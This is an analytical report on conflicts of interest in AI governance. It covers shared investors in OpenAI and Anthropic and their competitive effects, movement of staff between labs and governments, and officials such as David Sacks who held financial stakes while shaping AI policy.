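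In the report, staff wrote "at least one partnership" instead of naming it, to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which lab had accepted which term. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The sums are also badly out of date. For example, Anthropic's publicly reported spending commitment to Amazon was then at least $4 billion.

The commissioners disagreed about what to conclude. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its press release that the partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the facts but objected to the part on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions and told readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Melissa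 Holyoak joined him, and Ferguson became chair within days. His objection to the evidence was reasonable, since the study documented what investors could do but measured no effect on prices, products or safety. Britain's competition authority examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both cases.

### Sovereign funds and political families

Some investors are governments or have close links to them. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi own shares in Anthropic. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has also backed OpenAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. To buy the most advanced chips, the UAE needs export licences from the US Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. Sheikh Tahnoon therefore has an interest in both the success of the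 two labs and the department's decisions.

MGX has also done business with the US president's family. In 2025 it bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the Trump family partly owns.

Other investors have ties to the White House through relatives or former employees. Joshua Kushner, who founded Thrive Capital, is the brother of Donald Trump's son-in-law. This family link is closer than most, but Thrive isn't among the 95 shared investors because it has backed only one of OpenAI and Anthropic. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789 Capital, an investor in xAI. Peter Thiel once employed JD Vance, who became vice-president in 2025. Thiel co-founded Founders Fund, which owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

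These links give investors a way to reach officials, but they are not evidence that anyone used it. An official whose relative owns shares is also in a different position from an official who owns shares.

### How shared owners could soften competition

Economists have tried to measure how much shared owners weaken the incentive to compete. They adjust the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the standard measure of market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A market split equally between two labs scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

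The HHI ignores who owns the companies. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a modified HHI that adds a term for shared owners:

MHHI = HHI + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Here sⱼ is lab j's market share, βᵢⱼ is the fraction of lab j's profits that belongs to investor i, and γᵢⱼ is that investor's share of control over lab j. The formula assumes that managers try to maximise what their lab's owners earn from all their holdings, weighting each owner's earnings by that owner's share of control. The final fraction is the value that lab j's managers place on a dollar of lab k's profit relative to a dollar of lab j's.

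Suppose two labs each have half the market. A different founder owns 50% of each lab, and one investor owns 10% of both. The other 40% of each lab is split among holders whose stakes are too small to affect the calculation, and each holder's control is proportional to its stake. The top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because only the investor owns part of both labs. The bottom is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. The result is about 0.0385, so each lab's managers value a dollar earned by the rival at about four cents. The sum counts the pair of labs twice, once from each side, so the increase is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.0385, or about 192 points.

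| Owners of each lab | Value placed on $1 of the rival's profit | Increase | Modified HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder with 50%, shared investor with 10% | $0.04 | 192 | 5,192 |
| The same, but the shared investor has no votes | $0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| No founder; shared investor with 10%, everyone else dispersed | $1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

For comparison, US regulators applying the 2023 merger guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points in a market already above 1,800.

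The last row is hard to believe. An investor that owns a tenth of each lab, with no founder to oppose it, is treated as the full owner of both, and the two labs are treated as a monopoly. This result comes entirely from the assumption about control, but in reality managers with dispersed shareholders often do largely what they want.

Anthropic looks most like the case in the middle row, since its founders are in control and Amazon and Google have no votes. The two companies' shares gain votes only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. On this measure, Amazon's stakes in both labs would add nothing through Anthropic's own decisions.

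Google's non-voting shares don't let it instruct Anthropic, but they still give it a reason to compete a little less hard with its own Gemini models. Suppose a price cut would earn Google $100 million in profit and cost Anthropic $100 million. As a 13.4% owner of Anthropic, Google would bear $13.4 million of that loss, so the cut would be worth only $86.6 million to it. For a non-voting stake, the extra term in the index is the stake multiplied by the two companies' market shares. If Google and Anthropic each had half the market, that would be 0.134 × 50 × 50 = 335 points, more than the shared investor adds in the first row.

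### The airline study and its critics

The best-known test of the theory comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared fares on US routes between 2001 and 2014. The same large asset managers owned shares in most of the big carriers, but different carriers competed on different routes, so the modified HHI varied across routes and over time. Fares tended to rise when shared ownership on a route rose. The study estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate owners.

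Shared ownership might have risen on routes that were becoming expensive for other reasons, so Azar and colleagues studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined the two firms' airline shares and had little to do with any particular route. Fares rose more on routes where the deal increased shared ownership more.

Critics have focused on the index, which combines ownership with market shares. An airline that raises its fares on a route will usually lose passengers there, which changes its market share and moves the index even if nobody has bought or sold stock. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, found that the correlation came from the market shares in the formula and not from ownership or control. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive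 Effects of Common Ownership*, modelled demand and costs directly and found no evidence that shared owners raised fares. O'Brien helped develop the modified HHI, which gives his doubts about this use of it some extra weight.

The critics are more convincing about the index, and the 3% to 7% figure should not be applied to AI. The incentive behind it is still plausible. AI labs also differ from airlines in that founders have much more power than airline managers, and prices and products change far faster than the number of seats on a route between two cities.

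Venture capital is a closer comparison. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that investors in drug start-ups who had stakes in competing projects tended to hold back the one that lagged behind. The paper suggests that this mostly saved money on duplicated research and, to a lesser extent, increased market power. Most venture firms now own too little of OpenAI or Anthropic to hold either of them back.

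### Safety spending and lobbying

Shared owners could, in principle, make labs safer. Suppose a safety project would cost lab A $20 million and save lab A and lab B $15 million each, because both can use the method or because it prevents an accident that would hurt the whole industry. Someone who owns only lab A would reject the project, since lab A loses $5 million. An investor with 10% of both would gain $1 million and should support it. In *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, López and Vives (2019) also find that overlapping owners can lead companies to do more research in general when enough of the benefit spills over to rivals. An investor who owns part of both labs also has less to gain from a race between them.

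There are reasons to doubt that this happens much. Investors lose money from harm to the public only if it lowers the value of their shares, and an investor with stakes in several labs loses less if one of them fails badly. The largest shareholders' contracts also reward growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. A lab that held back a profitable model to fix a safety problem could miss such a target and lose the money. These terms would create that pressure even if Google owned nothing else in AI.

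No published study appears to have measured how shared investors affect safety spending at the labs, and doing so would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic share 95 investors, so comparing the two labs is little help in measuring the effect of the overlap. Comparisons over time are also difficult because the overlap grew alongside revenue, computing power and political attention, making their effects hard to separate. The labs also don't publish comparable safety budgets.

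The same theory applies to lobbying, because a favourable rule benefits every lab it covers, while only the lab that lobbies for it pays for the lobbying. Labs have lobbied jointly at least once. In the summer of 2026, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two labs were lobbying to ensure that new federal requirements for frontier models also covered Meta and SpaceXAI, the merged company behind xAI.

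Shared investors are a poor explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic's agreement here. Many of those investors also own part of xAI and would gain little from rules that burdened it to help the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic had a simpler motive, which was to avoid bearing costs that their competitors escaped. They also still disagree on other policy proposals, despite their shared investors.

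## Moves between AI labs and government

OpenAI and Anthropic have each hired more than a dozen senior officials from the Biden administration, and governments have recruited researchers from the labs to test AI models. Former officials can use their contacts and inside knowledge to help the labs that hire them. People who join government from a lab may still feel loyal to it, and those who later return to a lab also have a future employer to consider while in office.

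### The count of former Biden officials

The fullest public count of moves out of government appears to be *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group. On 3 August it listed 98 former senior officials who had gone to work for AI companies or joined their boards. On 12 August the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

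The group searched for former executive branch employees at AI companies, judged their seniority by their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It included companies that depend significantly on AI, but not those that merely use it. Its definition of an AI company is still very broad and covers chipmakers, defence contractors, venture capital firms, lobbying groups and consultancies with clients in the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together employ 45 of the people on the list, fewer than half.

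Few of the officials the group describes had regulated AI labs. Two of OpenAI's hires came from the office that subsidised American chip factories, and two others had worked at the Defense Department. Anthropic hired three former National Security Council staff. It also hired Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. With hires like these, favouritism in government contracts is a more obvious worry than lenient regulation.

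The Revolving Door Project aims to keep the people on its list out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. Readers can still check the list against each named person's career. But the list comes from a targeted search for officials who joined AI companies, so it doesn't show how many went elsewhere.

The tracker therefore provides no baseline for comparison. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, and 98 people would be about 2.5% of that number. The right pool could be smaller, because many of those posts are junior, or larger, because people came and went over four years. Even if we knew the right pool, we would also need to know how many officials joined banks or law firms instead to interpret the percentage. The timing also matters because Biden's appointees lost their jobs in January 2025, when AI companies were growing fast. The group accepts that the Trump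 administration's cuts may also have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay.

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the Trump administration, the EU institutions or the UK. The Revolving Door Project profiles individual Trump officials in a series called "AI Villains", but the profiles do not show how common such moves are.

France has better general data, because ministers and many officials need an opinion from an ethics authority, the HATVP, before they take a private job. The HATVP issued 641 opinions on job moves in 2025, more than 60% of them on moves to the private sector. It attached conditions in 76.7% of its opinions and refused permission in 3% (HATVP, 2026). The Observatoire des multinationales, a French campaign group, collected a sample of more than 500 moves between January 2022 and January 2025. Both datasets cover all industries, and neither can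 be used to calculate a rate for AI.

In Britain, the evidence consists of individual cases. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office.

### From the White House to OpenAI and venture capital

Three of the best-known people to leave government for the AI industry did so within a year.

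| Person | Government post | Next role in AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser, April to August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, from July 2026 | About 11 months |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House adviser, January 2025 to June 2026 | Raising a venture fund for AI companies | Less than six months |
| Cédric O | French secretary of state for digital affairs, March 2019 to May 2022 | Co-founder of Mistral AI, from April 2023 | 11 months |

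Ball was the main author of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* also calls him the primary architect of two executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI. These policies helped OpenAI, but also its American competitors.

At OpenAI, Ball leads a small team that works on legislative proposals and the lab's internal governance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), the team's subjects include catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and the relationship between labs and governments. Ball remains a non-resident fellow at the foundation, a right-wing think tank.

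Ball said he saw frontier labs as a new kind of institution and wanted to help shape one, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He has often criticised both the industry and the government, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would benefit from having him test its thinking. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) was more sceptical, noting that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models a week earlier.

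It is hard to argue that the hope of a job at OpenAI shaped Ball's work in the White House. In 2024, before he joined the government, he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for large models. OpenAI opposed it too. But the hire gives OpenAI someone who knows how the administration developed its AI policy and who worked with Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office.

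Ball's think tank also connects him to CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who used to direct the think tank's AI policy team, is now a senior adviser at CAISI. The link is weak because having worked for the same think tank does not show that two people still talk or agree.

Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, before he became a White House AI adviser. *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026) reports that he is leaving the post, where he helped design the AI Action Plan and a national framework for AI policy. He also helped broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

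Krishnan gave no reason when he announced his departure but said he intended to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" on AI, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The Next Web wrote that he planned to start an outside institution to influence AI policy. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, citing Bloomberg, said he would also remain an adviser. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* later reported, citing three people familiar with his plans, that he was raising money to invest in growth- and later-stage companies.

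An official who expects to return to venture capital gains if AI companies in general become more valuable. Any bias would therefore favour the whole industry rather than a prospective employer, which makes it harder to detect by comparing how the official treated different labs. Nothing public shows that Krishnan planned the fund while he was in office.

### Cédric O and Mistral

France's ethics authority examined O's plans as soon as he left office, so his case is better documented than the two American ones. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) allowed him to open a consultancy on several conditions. He could not work for or invest in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or proposed official decisions about in the previous three years. He could not lobby most of his former ministries until May 2025. He also could not lobby ministers and certain aides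 who had served at the same time as him for three years.

Mistral AI, now France's leading AI lab, did not exist while O was a minister. He could not have supervised it, so the condition on investments did not clearly apply. He co-founded it through his consultancy, held shares in it and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The authority had only suggested that he consult it before buying a stake in a digital company or taking one as a client. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group, wrongly wrote that the authority had forbidden him to own shares in tech companies.

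During O's ten months as an adviser, the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory describes him as Mistral's main lobbyist and says he had an outsized influence on France's opposition to strict rules for general-purpose models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness, although as a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation". His Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million.

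O told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed at all (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He said he had supported the original draft, which regulated AI according to its use, and objected to later provisions that regulated powerful models whatever their use. He dated those provisions to September 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the European Parliament proposed obligations for general-purpose models in June that year, but that was still a year after he left office.

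O's two positions can be consistent, since a person can want more regulation of AI and still dislike rules based on the computing power used to train a model. He also told the inquiry that he regretted a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as products for children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, so those rules would cost it money, which makes it harder to dismiss his views as self-interest.

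It is also unclear how much Mistral needed O to gain access to the government. The founder of another French start-up, Dust, attended a dinner with President Macron and wrote that, a week later, the state made an announcement based on his comments. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and Corporate Europe Observatory names no former minister on the company's staff. Both governments wanted national AI champions, and Mistral would probably have gained access without O. He may have made its lobbying more effective, but the size of that effect is unknown.

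Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the ethics authority had opened a file on him. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked the authority's president, Jean Maïa, about an unnamed former digital minister whose career matched O's. Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026).

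The authority set much the same conditions for Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI until October 2025. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) cleared her to open a consultancy and again only invited her to check with the authority before taking an AI company as a client. Six days earlier, the government had made her its ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The authority had no power to decide whether she could do both jobs at once and left that to her superiors.

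### Knowledge or contacts

A lab may hire a former official for expertise, which can improve its proposals, or for access to old colleagues, which gives it an advantage over anyone who cannot afford such a hire. The best evidence on whether employers pay for expertise or access comes from studies of lobbyists in Washington.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist keeps their knowledge of law and procedure but loses a contact in power. The lobbyists' revenue fell immediately by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year at the median, and did not recover. The drop also appeared in a small group of unexpected exits, so it was probably not caused by lobbyists or clients preparing for the senator's retirement.

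The 24% measures the loss of one contact. A former Senate aide usually knows other people in Congress, so the remaining 76% is not all payment for expertise.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) used campaign donations to infer which politicians lobbyists were connected to. When a politician moved to a committee with a different subject, connected lobbyists tended to follow and lobby on the new subject. A health policy specialist would have little reason to start lobbying on defence just because a contact had moved to a defence committee. The study also found that some lobbyists were experts whom even politicians from the opposing party would listen to, but connections brought lobbyists a more consistent premium than expertise did. Both studies examine what clients pay for, and neither shows that the clients got the laws they wanted.

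If the same holds for AI, the former Biden officials should have lost some of their value to the labs when their party left the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic still employed dozens of them 19 months later, in August 2026. That suggests the labs wanted their knowledge, but the former officials may also know career staff who stayed in government, or be useful again under a future Democratic president. A lab can also gain contacts in a new administration by hiring outside lobbyists, without replacing its staff. Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million in the first half of 2026, and one of them, Ballard Partners, has ties to Trump.

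OpenAI's hiring for state policy suggests that it recruits for both contacts and expertise. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, will cover the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast. Contacts seem to matter for both posts, though both people also have experience in corporate policy. Expertise looks more important for a third hire, Thomas MacLellan, who has more than 20 years' experience in cybersecurity and public policy and will work on state cyber defence.

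Some people work elsewhere between leaving government and joining a lab. Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, worked at a law firm before she became OpenAI's vice president of global policy, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*. A count of people who moved directly from government to a lab would leave her out.

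### Lab staff in government

The case for hiring from the labs is strongest at the institutes that test AI models. A model may not show a dangerous ability unless the tester gives it the right prompts, tools or extra training. People who have built such models are more likely to know what to try and to notice when a lab's own test was too easy. Few people outside the labs have this experience. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI to senior technical posts. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* stresses the machine learning and cybersecurity expertise of CAISI's scientists. CAISI's advisers include Christiano, who now also helps govern OpenAI.

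A background at a lab can also lead to someone losing a government job. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays Washington Post reporting that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department told Mitchell, for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

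The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then took over as acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House was also losing expertise. Sacks and Krishnan departed, and the national cyber director's head of policy planned to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

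Burns's removal suggests that labs cannot rely on former employees in government to protect them. It also suggests that if an administration accepts people only from labs it likes, the testers will know those labs much better than the others, which will have reason to doubt that the tests are fair.

Testing staff also leave for the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), announced her departure in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), she said no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. Later that year she joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had agreed to test, to lead a team that promotes socially useful applications of Claude. The job is not a lobbying one, and no public evidence suggests she was lenient with Anthropic. But testers with the skills governments need will often be the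 people labs most want to hire.

Some advisers keep ties to industry while they work for government. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI until March 2027. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of EU AI rules. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), the Commission said that he would suspend several other roles, including those at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, and that it had set up safeguards for his return to industry.

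The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a letter from four campaign groups, argued that no safeguards could make the envoy impartial while he chaired a company that lobbies on the AI Act. The need for expertise is a weaker defence here than it is for model testers, because many people who understand how factories use AI don't chair a company that wants the rules changed.

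## Officials and advisers with a financial stake in AI companies

An official who owns part of an AI lab gains as soon as a decision raises the lab's value, without the lab having to do anything in return, while an official who hopes for a job there has to wait and may never get it. But a stake is easier to police, because an ethics officer can look it up, value it and ask the official to sell, whereas there is no record of what job an official hopes for. Under American law, owning shares can make an official's ordinary work a crime, but wanting a job can't do so until talks about it begin.

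### What section 208 forbids

The main rule is 18 USC 208, a criminal statute set out in the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It bars executive branch staff from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they knowingly have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser with no decision-making power can still break the law. The ban also covers special government employees, paid or unpaid.

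An official's own interests also count as including those of a spouse, a minor (but not adult) child, a general partner, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and any organisation with which the official is negotiating a job.

Whether officials can work on a decision that affects their own finances depends largely on whether it counts as a "particular matter". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019), the term covers decisions focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them, but not broad policy that affects a large and varied group. The effect on the official's finances also has to be direct and predictable. An official with Nvidia shares therefore could not work on an export licence for Nvidia, and probably not on a rule for all makers of advanced chips. Helping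 to write a national plan for AI across the whole economy might well be legal, even if the plan raised Nvidia's share price more than any single licence would.

An official with a financial conflict can sell the interest, recuse from the matter, or ask for a waiver. Anyone who takes none of these steps can face a fine of up to $50,000 per violation or up to five years in prison. The Office of Government Ethics has exempted some interests that are too small or remote to matter.

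The statute allows two kinds of waiver. Any official can ask for the standard one, which requires a written finding in advance that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's integrity. Special government employees on federal advisory committees can instead get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is looser because even a very large stake can pass if the need is great enough. In both cases, the person responsible for the appointment makes the decision, and that person presumably wanted the official in the job.

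### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks shaped the Trump administration's AI policy while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded in 2017. Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar in December 2024. His formal title was special advisor, and he took no government pay. Sacks accepted the role on the condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

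Special government employee status let Craft go on paying Sacks while he served in government, but it limited him to 130 days of government work in any 365-day period. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded that limit. By 17 September 2025, 167 working days had passed since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as czar. Sacks had planned to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, which would mean about 125 working days a year in Washington, only five below the limit. Any day with more than trivial government work counts toward the limit.

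The White House granted Sacks one waiver for crypto, dated 5 March 2025, and another for AI. The New York Times dates both to March, but Axios (2025) reported that the White House did not post the AI waiver online until 13 June. In the meantime, Sacks negotiated a large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates.

| | Sold or being sold | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crypto | Over $200 million held by Sacks and Craft, including at least $85 million of his own | 20 investments, including Craft's 7.8% of the crypto company BitGo |
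| AI | Stakes in Meta, Amazon, xAI and others | 449 investments with ties to AI, by The New York Times' count |

The crypto waiver quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* covers matters that affect the digital asset industry in general, which is a little narrower than the blanket waiver the article describes. Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for every crypto company but had no permission to rule on one company's case.

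Sacks's waiver relied on percentages, putting the private crypto stakes he kept at under 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter from Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). 3.8% of a $500,000 portfolio is $19,000, but 3.8% of a $1 billion portfolio is $38 million, a large sum to disregard. Sacks is a billionaire, but the value of his portfolio is not publicly known because his disclosure form is confidential.

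The White House consulted the Office of Government Ethics about the crypto waiver, as the law requires, but said in the waiver that the decision was its own. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, which fairly describes their legal effect. She also believes they were meant to let Sacks profit, but nothing in the public record proves that.

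### The New York Times investigation and Sacks's reply

A New York Times investigation published on 30 November 2025 counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks directly or through Craft, including 449 with ties to AI. His filings classified only 11 of those 449 as AI interests. They listed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. For example, the AI waiver described Palantir as "software as a service", while the company advertised AI-powered automation on its website.

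The White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, "over 99 percent" of the holdings that could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. That figure and The New York Times's count of 449 investments can both be true. The White House counted only investments it regarded as potential conflicts, though it conceded in the waiver that many of the software companies would probably use AI in future. The Times counted any company that promoted AI products or services, which by 2025 included much of the software industry. It also had no values for the stakes, so the 449 investments could be worth a lot or fairly little.

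The investigation connected several of his policies to people and companies that stood to gain:

- Sacks argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips more freely abroad and struck the deal to send 500,000 American chips to the Emirates. Analysts estimated that Nvidia could make up to $200 billion from it. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said none of his holdings benefited.
- He promoted the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies with a fixed price. BitGo works with stablecoin issuers, and Craft's stake in it was worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Hoffman said the law held no specific benefit for BitGo.
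- His podcast, *All-In*, asked sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a White House AI summit in July 2025. The president's chief of staff intervened to stop it from being the only host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the summit.

Sacks also stayed on the board of Glue, a start-up with an AI-assisted chat service. Hoffman said this "was allowed". But section 208 treats a company's financial interests as its directors' own, so the board seat created a possible conflict whatever Glue's shares were worth.

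Sacks said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He may be right, since anyone who sold AI shares in early 2025 missed large gains. But his filings omit the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't check whether he lost money, as he claims, or profited, as his critics suspect. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had concluded that he had no conflicts among his firm's investments, but if so, it is unclear why he needed waivers.

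Sacks's lawyers had a stronger argument. They said Congress had created the special government employee role to bring in people from the private sector, according to a letter described in TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. They also accused the newspaper of playing down similar conflicts among Democrats, such as Anita Dunn, an adviser to Joe Biden. Dozens of technology executives defended Sacks online, and Fortune (2025) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who responded to the article.

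Nobody has shown that the investments changed what Sacks did. He had spent decades around people who wanted less regulation of technology, and he would probably have argued for it even with no money at stake. Even Steve Bannon, one of his fiercest critics on the right, told NPR that he had a bigger problem with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest. Sacks's waivers still left the public to guess at his motives, which waivers are supposed to prevent.

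### Sacks after leaving the White House post

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Warren had already addressed him as the council's chair a year earlier. The council cannot make rules, but the president still seems to have listened to him.

On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but he rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The weaker order he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary government review of new models from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*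 (2026). This is the clearest public sign that an adviser with a stake in the industry affected an oversight measure, though the account of his role is second-hand.

*Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that White House officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. That same month, the CBS News article *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

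Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group that campaigns against AI rules, are the president and chief operating officer of Sacks's firm, Craft. Craft said that they serve in a personal capacity and that the firm neither funds the group nor takes part in it. The group has repeated Sacks's warnings that a government-coordinated slowdown, which some AI companies want, would lead to regulatory capture. Sacks disagrees with those companies on this point, so he is not simply speaking for them. However, a portfolio of hundreds of start-ups would also do well under light rules, so the policy he believes in is again one that would benefit his investments.

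### The president's exemption and the Trump family

Section 208 does not apply to the president or vice-president. The Justice Department explained why in 1974, when Congress was considering Nelson Rockefeller for vice-president. It argued that a president who had to recuse could not perform duties that only a president can perform, such as signing bills. It also thought that requiring recusal might add a qualification for office to the three in the Constitution. No court has ruled on either argument. Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989.

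The Office of Government Ethics advised in *President and Vice President not Subject to 18 U.S.C. §§ 202-209* (1983) that federal conflict-of-interest law did not bind the president or vice president, though they should behave as if it did. The STOCK Act, a later law, does cover the president, but its recusal rule concerns future jobs. The rule would apply to a president who was negotiating a job with a lab, who would have to recuse from matters that affected it, but not to one who owned the lab.

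Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has not put his assets in a blind trust. In September 2026 The Washington Post reported that his family's businesses had become increasingly intertwined with the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow the technology down. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the newspaper's finding that he has also continued to buy and sell stocks in office. When reporters raised the family's businesses in 2025, the White House replied that his children managed his assets in a trust and that he had no conflicts of interest. That arrangement does not solve the problem, because a president who knows what he owns can tell which decisions would raise its value.

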